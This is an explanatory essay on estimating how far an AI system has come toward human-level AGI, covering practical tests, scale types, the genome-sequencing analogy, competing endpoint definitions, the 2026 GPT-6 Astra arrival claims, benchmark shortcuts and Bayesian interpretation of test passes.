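# How Far Along Is It? Estimating an AI System's Progress Toward Human-Level AGI, and the Theories Behind the Percentages

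## Practical tests and the question of partial progress

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches a human in breadth and level of ability, though the exact standard differs from author to author. Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore, who were working on an AGI design called OpenCog, asked in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011) how anyone could tell that an unfinished system was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. They suspected that any answer would have to depend on a theory of what general intelligence is.

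Others have since estimated a progress fraction, the share of the distance from some starting point to AGI that a system has covered. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's model GPT-5 at 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses stricter scoring that penalises uneven abilities, and gives the same model 24%. The gap must come from the scoring method, since the model is the same. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the company at 80% in August 2026, as 董 relays from TIME magazine in *OpenAI押注Astra*.

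### Tests of arrival and tests along the way

Goertzel and Wigmore thought it was easier to define tests for human-level AGI than to measure partial progress toward it. A machine passes the Turing Test if it convinces human judges in a text chat that it is a person. The video Turing Test is the same, but over video. A robot college student would have to complete university, graded the same way as everyone else. Goertzel and Wigmore wrote that researchers disagreed about which of these goals was the most meaningful but broadly agreed that goals of this kind made sense.

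Little had changed three years later. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) concluded that measures of the arrival of human-level AGI may be "relatively straightforward", while measures of partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind still saw "no clear framework" for measuring progress.

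The optimism about recognizing AGI when it arrives now seems a little too generous. Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, writes that when people ask AGI researchers how they will know they have succeeded, the researchers have to reply that they don't yet know. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, recounts that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the same briefing. Still, an arrival test has the practical advantage that anyone who accepts graduation from university as the standard can interpret the result without an opinion about how minds work. The drawback is that every unfinished system gets the same failing result, whether it is nearly complete or barely begun.

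A test of partial progress therefore has to be a smaller task that an incomplete system might pass. Goertzel and Wigmore gave four examples, which they called practical tests. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap Goertzel wrote with eleven others, describes very similar tasks in more detail.

The best known is the coffee test. It goes back to Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the roadmap's version, a robot knocks at the door of an ordinary home, explains itself and enters once the householder lets it in. The householder has agreed to the trial but has no connection with the robot's makers. The robot then has to find the kitchen, locate the supplies and equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another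 room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Most ten-year-olds can make the coffee with a little experience.

Two of the tests concern understanding. In one, a system reads a story or watches it on video, then answers plain and more abstract questions about what happened. Adams and colleagues add a variant in which the system retells the story in another medium, such as putting a cartoon into words. The other test is the elementary school reading curriculum, with the assessments that children take. This is harder than it sounds because early picture books tell much of the story through pictures, so the system must recognise the characters and work out from a single pose what they are doing. Readers must also judge an author's purpose and look for misinformation.

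The last test is to learn an arbitrary video game, either from experience alone or from experience plus the instructions. Adams and colleagues would include games that the system's developers did not know about before the competition. The system would get the picture, the sound and a controller, but no access to the game's internal workings, and would have to experiment to find out what kind of game it was.

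### What a pass implies

A machine that passes one of these tests has not necessarily reached a milestone, because it may lack the many other abilities that a person who can do the task usually has. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) argues that a machine that makes coffee or understands a story shows intelligence, but not necessarily general intelligence. Goertzel and Wigmore had noticed that researchers disagreed about every such test. Some thought the task contained the crux of the whole problem, so no system could pass without being far along. Others thought a system could find a shortcut and pass without the general ability that the test was supposed to reveal. Goertzel and Wigmore thought the only way to find out who was right was for many people to try very hard for a long time.

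They accordingly described the value of a practical test as a conditional. With letters added, it runs:

*IF a system passes test X with architecture Y, THEN theory Z implies a certain amount of progress toward human-level AGI.*

A system's architecture (*Y*) is its parts and the way they work together, and theory *Z* is a set of assumptions about what general intelligence requires. The progress fraction *p* depends on both, as well as on the test result (*X*), so *p* = *f*<sub>Z</sub>(*X*, *Y*), where the choice of theory determines the function *f*. A news report that a robot has made coffee in a stranger's kitchen provides *X* but not *Y* or *Z*. The conditional applies only to passes, so it doesn't justify concluding from a failure that a system has made no progress.

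In the discussion below the post, Goertzel granted that a team working within one approach can measure its progress in a way that makes sense "conditional on your confidence in the basic approach". It is hard to find a measure based only on the system's accomplishments, which people could use without knowing the system's internals or trusting the principles behind it.

What a pass on the coffee test shows about progress toward AGI depends heavily on details the test leaves unspecified, such as how the robot was prepared. Imaginary robots with very different abilities could both pass. One has been loaded with a database of every coffee machine on the market, a long list of ready-made movements, and a routine for searching kitchens. The other has spent a week in various homes, where people showed it how to make coffee and let it practise, and it can learn other household chores in the same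 way. Hardly anyone would credit the database robot with much progress toward AGI, since its makers would have to start again for laundry, while the other robot could learn that task as it learned to make coffee.

Adams and colleagues thought the database would not get far. They argued that kitchens and containers vary so much that programming the movements in advance would be prohibitively expensive, and that the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. If they are right, a pass would be enough to reveal the architecture, and Y would no longer need a separate inspection. But their argument depends on a 2012 judgment about engineering costs, which can change. A year earlier, Goertzel, an author of both texts, had listed the coffee test among those that a significant share of AGI researchers expected somebody to game.

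The estimate for the robot that learned depends on the theory. Adams and colleagues call the coffee test demanding enough to be a "Turing test equivalent" for AGI with a body, because vision, speech, planning and manipulation must all work together toward one goal, and the robot must find the problems as well as solve them. For someone who thinks this coordination is central to general intelligence, a robot that passes is close to 100 percent.

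But the roadmap's next sentence calls the coffee test a special case of Nils Nilsson's employment test. Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, wanted machines that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. Someone who measures progress by the share of jobs machines can do will therefore count passing the coffee test as only a small part of the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a different score, which gives ten mental abilities a weight of 10% each. It leaves out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Even if making coffee earned the robot full marks for vision, hearing, reasoning and working memory, its score would be 40%. Pouring the coffee steadily would add nothing, although many roboticists consider it the hardest part of the task.

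Five theories of general intelligence lie behind most attempts to fill in Z. The first, favoured by Goertzel and Wigmore, is that intelligence comes from interacting components, which achieve little until nearly all of them are in place. They argued from this that partial progress may be unmeasurable in principle. The second, used by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats intelligence as a list of separate abilities that an examiner can test one at a time. The third is much older and treats intelligence as a single quantity that grows. In 1904, for example, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, *g*, sets a person's overall intellectual level. The fourth is that intelligence is efficient learning, so how a system acquires a skill matters more than the skill itself. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, came close to this view in a comment on the 2011 post, where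 he wrote that a coffee-making robot would interest him only if it could show a history of learning its skills, including making coffee. The fifth equates generality with breadth of tasks, and Nilsson's percentage of jobs is its plainest measure.

### Numbers that resemble a progress fraction

Several other figures turn up in the same conversations, often with a percent sign, and readers easily take them for progress fractions.

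A test score is the share of items a system gets right, which may differ from how far the system has come toward human-level AGI. Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of human competence, such as perception, memory and social interaction. They said that a system's makers could reasonably claim interesting progress if it did well on tasks from 25 percent of these areas, and "very substantial progress" at 50 percent. At 90 percent, the system would be almost there. They did not say that half the areas meant half the distance, and they stated that their roadmap offered no rigorous percentage.

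An episode from August 2026 shows why a benchmark score can be a poor measure of the fraction of progress made toward AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games, similar in spirit to the video-game test, in which an AI agent gets a grid and a few keys but neither the rules nor the goal. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% by itself and 100% inside a harness from the chip maker Nvidia. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and access to the test. This one left the model unchanged but added a memory that survived when the model's working context filled up, and a supervisor that pushed the agent to change strategy when it kept repeating itself. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objected that Nvidia's perfect result was only on the public demonstration games, not the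 full benchmark. If those games are also easier, they account for part of the gain. Even so, reading the two scores as fractions of progress would imply that adding a memory and a supervisor covered about 70 percent of the distance to AGI.

A system's percentile among humans is the share of people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues propose to give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and to place each system within the human range on ten mental faculties. Scoring at the 50th percentile on all ten would not mean that a system was halfway to AGI. It would already meet a standard set at the typical adult. It would fall short of a standard that required matching nearly everyone in the sample, but its percentile would not measure how much work remained. Reaching the level of the weakest human performer could take decades,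 and covering the rest of the human range could take a year. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly calls human-level intelligence "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

Percentiles also carry less information about machines than about people. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but Goertzel observed in the 2011 discussion that the programs that solved such analogies reasonably well had no useful capabilities.

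The probability of AGI by a given date describes a forecaster's confidence in a future event. A surge of investment or a new law could change it overnight, even if existing systems stayed the same. A forecaster might also believe that present systems have covered a tenth of the distance and still give even odds of AGI within five years, because they think a single missing discovery would quickly bring the rest.

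Most people want to know how many years remain, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* takes up the debate over that number. Converting a progress fraction into years requires assuming a speed. A project that has covered 60 percent of the way in six years needs four more at the same pace, two at double the pace, and perhaps twenty if the hardest problems come last. Brockman gave both kinds of number in one answer to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, putting progress at "70-80% there", by a personal definition, and AGI "within the next couple of years". Someone could accept his fraction and reject his date, or the reverse, without contradiction.

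## What a percentage of the way needs: an endpoint, a zero and a unit

A claim that a system is 57 percent of the way to AGI has the same form as a claim about a journey. It puts a starting point, a destination and a present position on one line, then divides the distance covered by the whole distance. With *f* standing for the progress fraction, the calculation is

*f* = (*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>) / (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>)

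where *x* is the system's present score, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the score at which progress begins, and *x*<sub>1</sub> is the score of a system that has just reached AGI.

The arithmetic is simple, but people who quote a percentage rarely specify every term. The term *x* requires a quantity that an unfinished system and an AGI both possess in different amounts. The term *x*<sub>1</sub> requires a definition of AGI precise enough to give it a score on the same scale. The zero, *x*<sub>0</sub>, usually gets the least attention, though it can change the result considerably. Suppose a system correctly answers 70 percent of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. It is 70 percent of the way to a perfect score if progress starts at zero, but 60 percent of the way (45 of 75 points) if progress starts at the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

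The subtractions also require a consistent unit, which is the hardest condition to meet. Ten points near the bottom of the scale must represent as much progress as ten points near the top, or the resulting percentage is meaningless.

### Order, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any other rising series of numbers would work just as well. Geologists use such a scale to rank minerals by which scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Although these ranks are evenly spaced, instruments that measure hardness directly show a far larger gap between corundum and diamond than between topaz and corundum.

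An interval scale has equal steps. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer, although the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

The progress fraction needs at least an interval scale. If water is being heated from 20°C to 100°C, it is halfway at 60°C. In Fahrenheit the three readings are 68, 140 and 212, and 140 is again halfway. The fraction always stays the same because switching between interval scales replaces every *x* with *ax* + *b*, and the *b* cancels in the subtractions and the *a* in the division. The scale therefore doesn't need a natural zero, as long as the speaker states which *x*<sub>0</sub> they are using.

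An ordinal scale can't determine what percentage of the way to AGI a system has come, because only the order of its scores has meaning. Suppose the starting point scores 0, a system scores 50 and AGI scores 100. Squaring the scores keeps their order but changes them to 0, 2,500 and 10,000, so the system drops from 50 percent of the way to 25 percent. Taking square roots instead lifts it to 71 percent. Raising the scores to the power 0.15 gives 90 percent, and the power 6.6 gives 1 percent. Some power gives any percentage between 0 and 100, and no observation about which system is better could show that one of these percentages is wrong.

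The two published figures for GPT-5 are well within reach of such stretching. Raising 0.57 to a power of about 2.5 turns it into 0.24, and the same operation applied to every model's total would leave the ranking by total unchanged. (The coherence-based measure gets to 24% by a different calculation.)

Stevens mostly left it to the researcher to say which type of scale they had. In *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume appeared in 1971, David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky listed the facts about the world that must hold to justify each type of scale, and proved how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. One way to justify an interval scale is to compare gaps. An observer must be able to judge whether the gap between systems A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, and these judgements must be consistent. If A is further above B than D is above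 E, and B is further above C than E is above F, then A must be further above C than D is above F. With enough systems and a few more technical conditions, these judgements fix the progress fraction.

Luce and the statistician John Tukey had found another way in 1964, called conjoint measurement. It starts from an outcome that depends on two factors, such as a system's ability and a task's difficulty. If the order of the outcomes follows certain patterns across many combinations, that order alone gives both factors interval scales. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure AI progress, because tests provide orders, but the patterns have to be present. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has complained for decades that his colleagues assume mental abilities are quantities without testing whether they are, and people who publish AGI percentages are open to the same complaint.

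Most test scores look like ratio scales, which makes the problem easy to miss. A score of 60 represents twice as many correct answers as a score of 30, but as measures of ability the two scores may give only an order, because the examiner decided how many easy and hard questions to include. A system that answers all the easy questions and none of the hard ones scores 50 percent if half the questions are hard, and 20 percent if four-fifths are.

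### One percent of a genome

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil likes to illustrate the choice of a wrong unit with the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. As Kurzweil (2007) tells it, the project was halfway through its fifteen-year schedule when sceptics pointed out that it had finished one percent. But one percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent, he says, "and that is exactly what happened". The precise number is log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6.

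When the Human Genome Project had collected 1 percent of the genome, it was 1 percent done if every base counts equally. If every doubling counts equally, the answer depends on where the count starts, which can't be zero because zero has no logarithm. Kurzweil puts the share collected by 1989 at one ten-thousandth. Getting from there to the whole genome takes 13.3 doublings, and getting to 1 percent takes exactly half of them, so the project was 50 percent done. If the count starts from a single base, it was 79 percent done. All three figures describe the same data, but someone told "1 percent" would make very different plans from someone told "79 percent."

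The project's record supports Kurzweil's claim of doubling better than his claim that the work was 1 percent done at the halfway point. Work began in October 1990, and the schedule's halfway point was in spring 1998. By October 1998 the laboratories had finished about 6 percent of the sequence. Unless the finished share grew sixfold in that half year, it had passed 1 percent well before halfway.

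The table compares what happened after October 1998 with two forecasts that someone could have made then. One assumes that the average pace of the first eight years continues, and the other assumes that the finished share doubles every year. The actual figure for 1999 is based on the 428.6 million finished bases counted by NHGRI, the US institute that helped lead the project. The next figure comes from the Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000). The 2001 figure comes from Francis Collins, the project's spokesman, as reported by Maher in *A Flood in Genomics*. The last figure, for the completed project, comes from *Opening remarks for T2T media briefing* by Green (2022), a later NHGRI director.

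| Date | Actually finished | Forecast at a steady pace | Forecast with yearly doubling | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4.1 |
| September 1999 | 14% | 7% | 11% | 2.8 |
| May 2000 | 20% | 7% | 17% | 2.3 |
| November 2001 | 55% | 8% | 50% | 0.9 |
| April 2003 | 92% | 9% | 100% (from late 2002) | 0.1 |

The steady-pace forecast was badly wrong, with the laboratories working until about 2124. The yearly-doubling forecast was very accurate for three years, and its predicted finish was only a few months before the project announced it was complete.

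Kurzweil's unit failed for the last 8 percent of the genome. That was about an eighth of a doubling, or six weeks' work at the old rate, but a complete sequence did not appear until March 2022. Green explained that this part of the genome consists largely of long repetitive stretches, which are hard to read and to put in the right place. Researchers had to wait for machines that could read over 100,000 bases at a time instead of about 500. The unit had worked only while the obstacle was the amount of sequencing.

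The choice of zero matters even for a project with a well-documented history. Green said that the last 8 percent of the human genome took almost twice as long as the first 92. Counting from 1990, the two periods are about 13 and 19 years, so the second was nearer one and a half times as long. BioWorld's *Telomere to telomere, the human genome is done* counts from a planning meeting in 1984, which makes both periods 19 years.

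Kurzweil applied the genome example to technology as a whole. According to *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), he believed that humanity was near its own "1% moment" and that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2027. That date looks much better now than it did to most readers in 2007, but the calculation needs a known total, and no one has one for intelligence. Geneticists knew roughly how many bases the genome had, so they could tell that they had sequenced 1 percent of it and not a hundredth of 1 percent, a difference of 6.6 doublings.

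### Choosing the endpoint

Even the Human Genome Project had several possible endpoints. When it announced its first draft on 26 June 2000, a manager at the Sanger Centre told reporters that it had covered 97 percent of the genome. Walgate noted in *Public or private?* that only 87 percent was sequenced, and only 24 percent met the "gold standard" of 99.99 percent accuracy. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* quoted a critic who called the point chosen for announcing completion "wholly arbitrary". Under NHGRI's (2003) definition, a finished sequence could still have gaps where the technology of the day could not reliably read the DNA, so the endpoint depended partly on what was feasible. In Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, a geneticist who kept an independent tally put the finished share at 92.3 percent and observed that the project had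 ruled some complex regions out of scope.

The candidate endpoints for AGI are much further apart. Hendrycks and colleagues define 100 percent as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A lower standard is the median human, and a much higher one is the best human expert in every field. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, instead describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

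Suppose a system scores 60 on a perfect scale of cognitive ability, with equal units and an agreed zero. The table uses invented human scores to show how much the system's percentage depends on the choice of endpoint.

| Endpoint | Position of 100% | Progress of the same system |
|---|---|---|
| Median human | 50 points | 120%, already past AGI |
| Well-educated adult | 75 points | 80% |
| Best experts in every field | 200 points | 30% |
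| Most economically valuable work | more than half of all such work | not on this scale |

The last row needs a different *x*, such as the share of work, by value, at which the system outperforms people. If that share is 15 percent and "most" means just over half, the system is about 30 percent of the way there. This figure happens to match the one for the best experts, but a change in wages would change it even if the system stayed the same.

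The labels themselves leave room for argument. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, so a system that beats the median human at bookkeeping may still be worse than almost every bookkeeper. The "well-educated adult" standard is also unclear. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a ten-item list by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, meant to make this standard concrete. The list reasonably includes mastering a new video game within hours, but it also includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult can do.

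The popular endpoint also changes over time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* as saying that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. Goertzel, who helped establish the term, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and other pioneers had always expected machines to go past it. If they were right, 100 percent is a point people chose partway through AI's development, and the technology need not change when a system passes it.

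### The arrival claims of September 2026

A claim that AGI has arrived is the special case *f* = 1. It needs only an endpoint, because a system at the endpoint is 100 percent of the way there whatever the starting point or unit.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

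Three days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. Huang had declared AGI before. In March, as Roytburg recounts, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that test, and no one had shown that Astra could pass it.

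A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither specified a "particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". The Next Web disagreed about Brockman, reporting that he had used the version in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans". But the charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, and Fried's account of the briefing gives no definition at all, so the AGI Society's finding seems better supported. It doesn't show that Brockman and Huang were wrong. Astra may well satisfy several reasonable definitions, and the AGI Society lists impressive results for it, including 97.6 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems. But nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived without knowing which definition it uses. In August OpenAI's Mark Chen had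 put the company at 80 percent, and a reader cannot tell whether the move from that figure to Brockman's "AGI era" reflects a better system or a less demanding endpoint.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered an explanation for why this vagueness caused so little trouble earlier. He compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. From far away, "the Bay Area" is a good enough description because every road there leads the same way, but as the driver gets close, they have to know which town they are going to.

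Suppose two possible destinations lie 2,900 and 2,950 miles from the start. After 1,450 miles, the driver has covered 50 percent of the way to one and 49 percent of the way to the other. After 2,850 miles, the fractions are 98 and 97 percent, but the distance left is 50 miles in one case and 100 in the other. So a vague endpoint can have little effect on the percentage and still make any estimate of the remaining distance unreliable.

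*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* earlier used a similar comparison, a holiday in New York, when discussing whether growing disagreement about the term is a sign that AGI is close. Growing disagreement is weak evidence at best, since people would also disagree more if the word had spread to new groups who use it differently. The travel comparison also assumes that the possible destinations are close together. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner describes three people whose meanings were far apart from the start: one uses the word for an OpenAI model of 2025 with access to tools, another for an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third for a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

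### Capability, work and time

Once the endpoint is settled, "halfway" can still mean half of the capability, half of the work or half of the time. A project can reach these points at different times, even when each is easy to measure.

In October 1998 the genome project had sequenced 6 percent of its bases. It had used about 64 percent of the time to its own finish in 2003, and about a quarter of the time to the complete sequence in 2022. The share of the work it had done is harder to state, but was certainly more than 6 percent, because the early bases had taken more effort than the later ones would. In 1999 NHGRI reported that pilot projects had brought the average cost down to between 20 and 30 cents a base.

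Software developers know the opposite pattern, in which the last part takes the longest. An old joke, usually credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, holds that the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the time and the last 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 software, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that for half of the total coding time, programmers would report that their coding was 90 percent finished. A programmer who has written 90 of 100 planned features can truthfully report 90 percent, but the remaining ten are often the ones that everybody has put off, and faults appear only when the parts have to run together. Many of the remaining tasks are not on the list yet, so the denominator grows as the work proceeds.

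Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, claimed in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. If he is right, the work done is proportional to the number of nines, which is −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *r*), where *r* is the success rate.

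Suppose a self-driving car must handle 99.999 percent, or five nines, of some kind of situation. Under Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, the makers of a car that handles 90 percent have done one-fifth of the work, although the car looks nine-tenths finished. At 99 percent they have done two-fifths. If two nines were enough, the 90 percent car would be halfway. If the standard were perfection, the work would never end and every car would stay at 0 percent. The choice of endpoint therefore matters much more when progress is measured in nines than when it is measured by the share of situations handled.

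Karpathy's rule and Kurzweil's story both use logarithms, but with opposite effects. Kurzweil takes the logarithm of what is finished, which makes a small beginning look like a long way, while Karpathy takes the logarithm of what still fails, which makes a good demonstration look like an early stage. Both preserve the order of systems, so ranking systems is no help in choosing between them. The choice depends on whether progress is limited by output that grows with investment, as it was for most of the genome, in which case Kurzweil's unit fits, or by an endless supply of rare and awkward cases, in which case Karpathy's fits.

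It is an open question which of these AGI resembles. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, leaned toward the second answer in 2023. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* reports that he used self-driving cars to explain why optimists underestimate how long a technology takes. But the idea that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience of one product. Many jobs also tolerate more errors than driving does, especially when a second system or person can check the result.

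Equal work per nine does not imply equal time either. If a laboratory doubles its staff or computing power, or if its models begin to do part of the research, the fifth nine could take less time than the second did. A scale with physical units can have the same problem. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is given in minutes. Those minutes measure task length, and it is a further assumption that going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten to twenty.

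### Ranking without percentages

One response is to give up the unit and keep the order. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of performance. Level 0 is no AI. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A separate dimension distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, which must reach the level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classified the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

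The scheme doesn't require anyone to say how large the step from competent to expert is, or whether it equals the step from emerging to competent. It therefore avoids the trick with squares and square roots, since stretching the scale changes no system's level. It also states an endpoint for each level, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can discover that one means "competent" and the other "superhuman". Morris and colleagues deliberately considered only what a system can do, not how it does it, so outsiders can apply the levels without access to the architecture. Morris called it "a very practical, empirical definition".

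The scheme is less practical than it sounds because, as Scientific American pointed out, the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human level for comparison. Two examiners who follow it faithfully could choose different tasks and put the same model on different levels. The scheme also can't rank some pairs of systems. Stockfish and ChatGPT, for example, each beat the other on one of the two dimensions, and the scheme gives no way to weigh one dimension against the other.

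Level 1 cannot be read as 20 percent of the way to level 5, because Morris and colleagues did not assume equal steps between the levels, which are numbered from 0 to 5. The scheme also cannot show movement within a level. Todd notes that the paper's 2025 update still had AI at emerging AGI, the level that ChatGPT held in 2023. Someone who followed the field only through the levels would have seen no progress in those two years.

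## What passing a test shows about a system

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same test result. A test is *sufficient* for AGI if any system that passes it is an AGI. It is *necessary* if every AGI would pass it, so a system that fails is not an AGI. A pass may also be only *evidence*, which should make an observer more confident that the system is an AGI without proving it.

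Being able to do long multiplication is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, since any AGI could do it and so can a pocket calculator. Passing the coffee test is usually treated as sufficient. Scientific American describes the test as a proposal that AGI will have arrived once a machine can make coffee in a stranger's home. Whether passing is also necessary depends on the definition of AGI. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee and fixing cars, and most of the field narrowed it when robotics fell behind computing. Under the narrower definitions, a system that fails the coffee test because it has no hands can still be an AGI.

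It is easy to imply by accident that every AGI must pass a given test. *a bad definition of agi* distinguishes two readings of a test on which a full score is supposed to mean AGI. The first, that some AGIs would score 100 percent, is hard to deny. The second, that all of them would, is a much stronger claim and probably false, because a capable system can use its strengths to get around a weakness. When Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, he conceded that a machine might fail it because it thought so differently from a person, but he wrote that this needn't trouble anyone if a machine passed.

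In 2026, careful claims about AGI are mostly about the evidence for it. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in one of two trials. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation behind the games, responded, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### Shortcuts and training on the test

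The classic example of a shortcut comes from Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin around 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to tiny movements that questioners made without noticing. Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, which wouldn't have stopped a horse that could do arithmetic, and Hans failed. Changing the conditions so that only the shortcut stops working is still the best way to expose one.

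Unlike Hans, a language model may have already seen the test questions and their answers, because it trains on much of the public internet. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI tested whether Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the test, ExploitBench, against 78.5% for an earlier model, but those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra* explains that the company therefore built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. New questions prevent a model from reciting remembered answers, but it may still have trained heavily on questions of the same type.

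A system can practise a task repeatedly without taking a shortcut. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles Fernando Flores, a robot operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee so that humanoids learn the movement. If the robot can then pour coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, it has learned much as a person would, but if it can pour only from that jug on that counter, its makers have trained it on the test.

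Good test designers therefore control which parts of a test are new to the system. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. *how to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes letting a judge design any experience, without revealing it in advance. This makes it nearly impossible to prepare for specific items, but systems that faced different judges are hard to compare.

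Richard Loosemore suggested in 2011 asking for a system's history of learning. Goertzel replied that developers could fake that too, by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it step by step. A robot's apparent skill may even come from a person controlling it. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) that most humanoids people see are under remote control or follow "very specific paths". A video of a humanoid at work is therefore weak evidence of its abilities unless its makers disclose how the robot was controlled.

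### How much a pass should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much shortcuts matter. Let *F* be the claim that a system is far along toward AGI. Then

P(*F* | pass) = P(pass | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(pass | *F*) P(*F*) + P(pass | not *F*) P(not *F*)]

Suppose an observer gives *F* a 10% chance before the test and thinks that a system that is far along would pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 systems are far along, and 90 of them pass. How much the observer's belief in *F* should rise after a pass depends on how many of the other 900 systems also pass. If 5% do, that adds 45 passes, so 90 of the 135 passes come from systems that are far along, and the belief rises to 67%. If half do, that adds 450 passes, and the belief rises only to 17%.

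| Share of other systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

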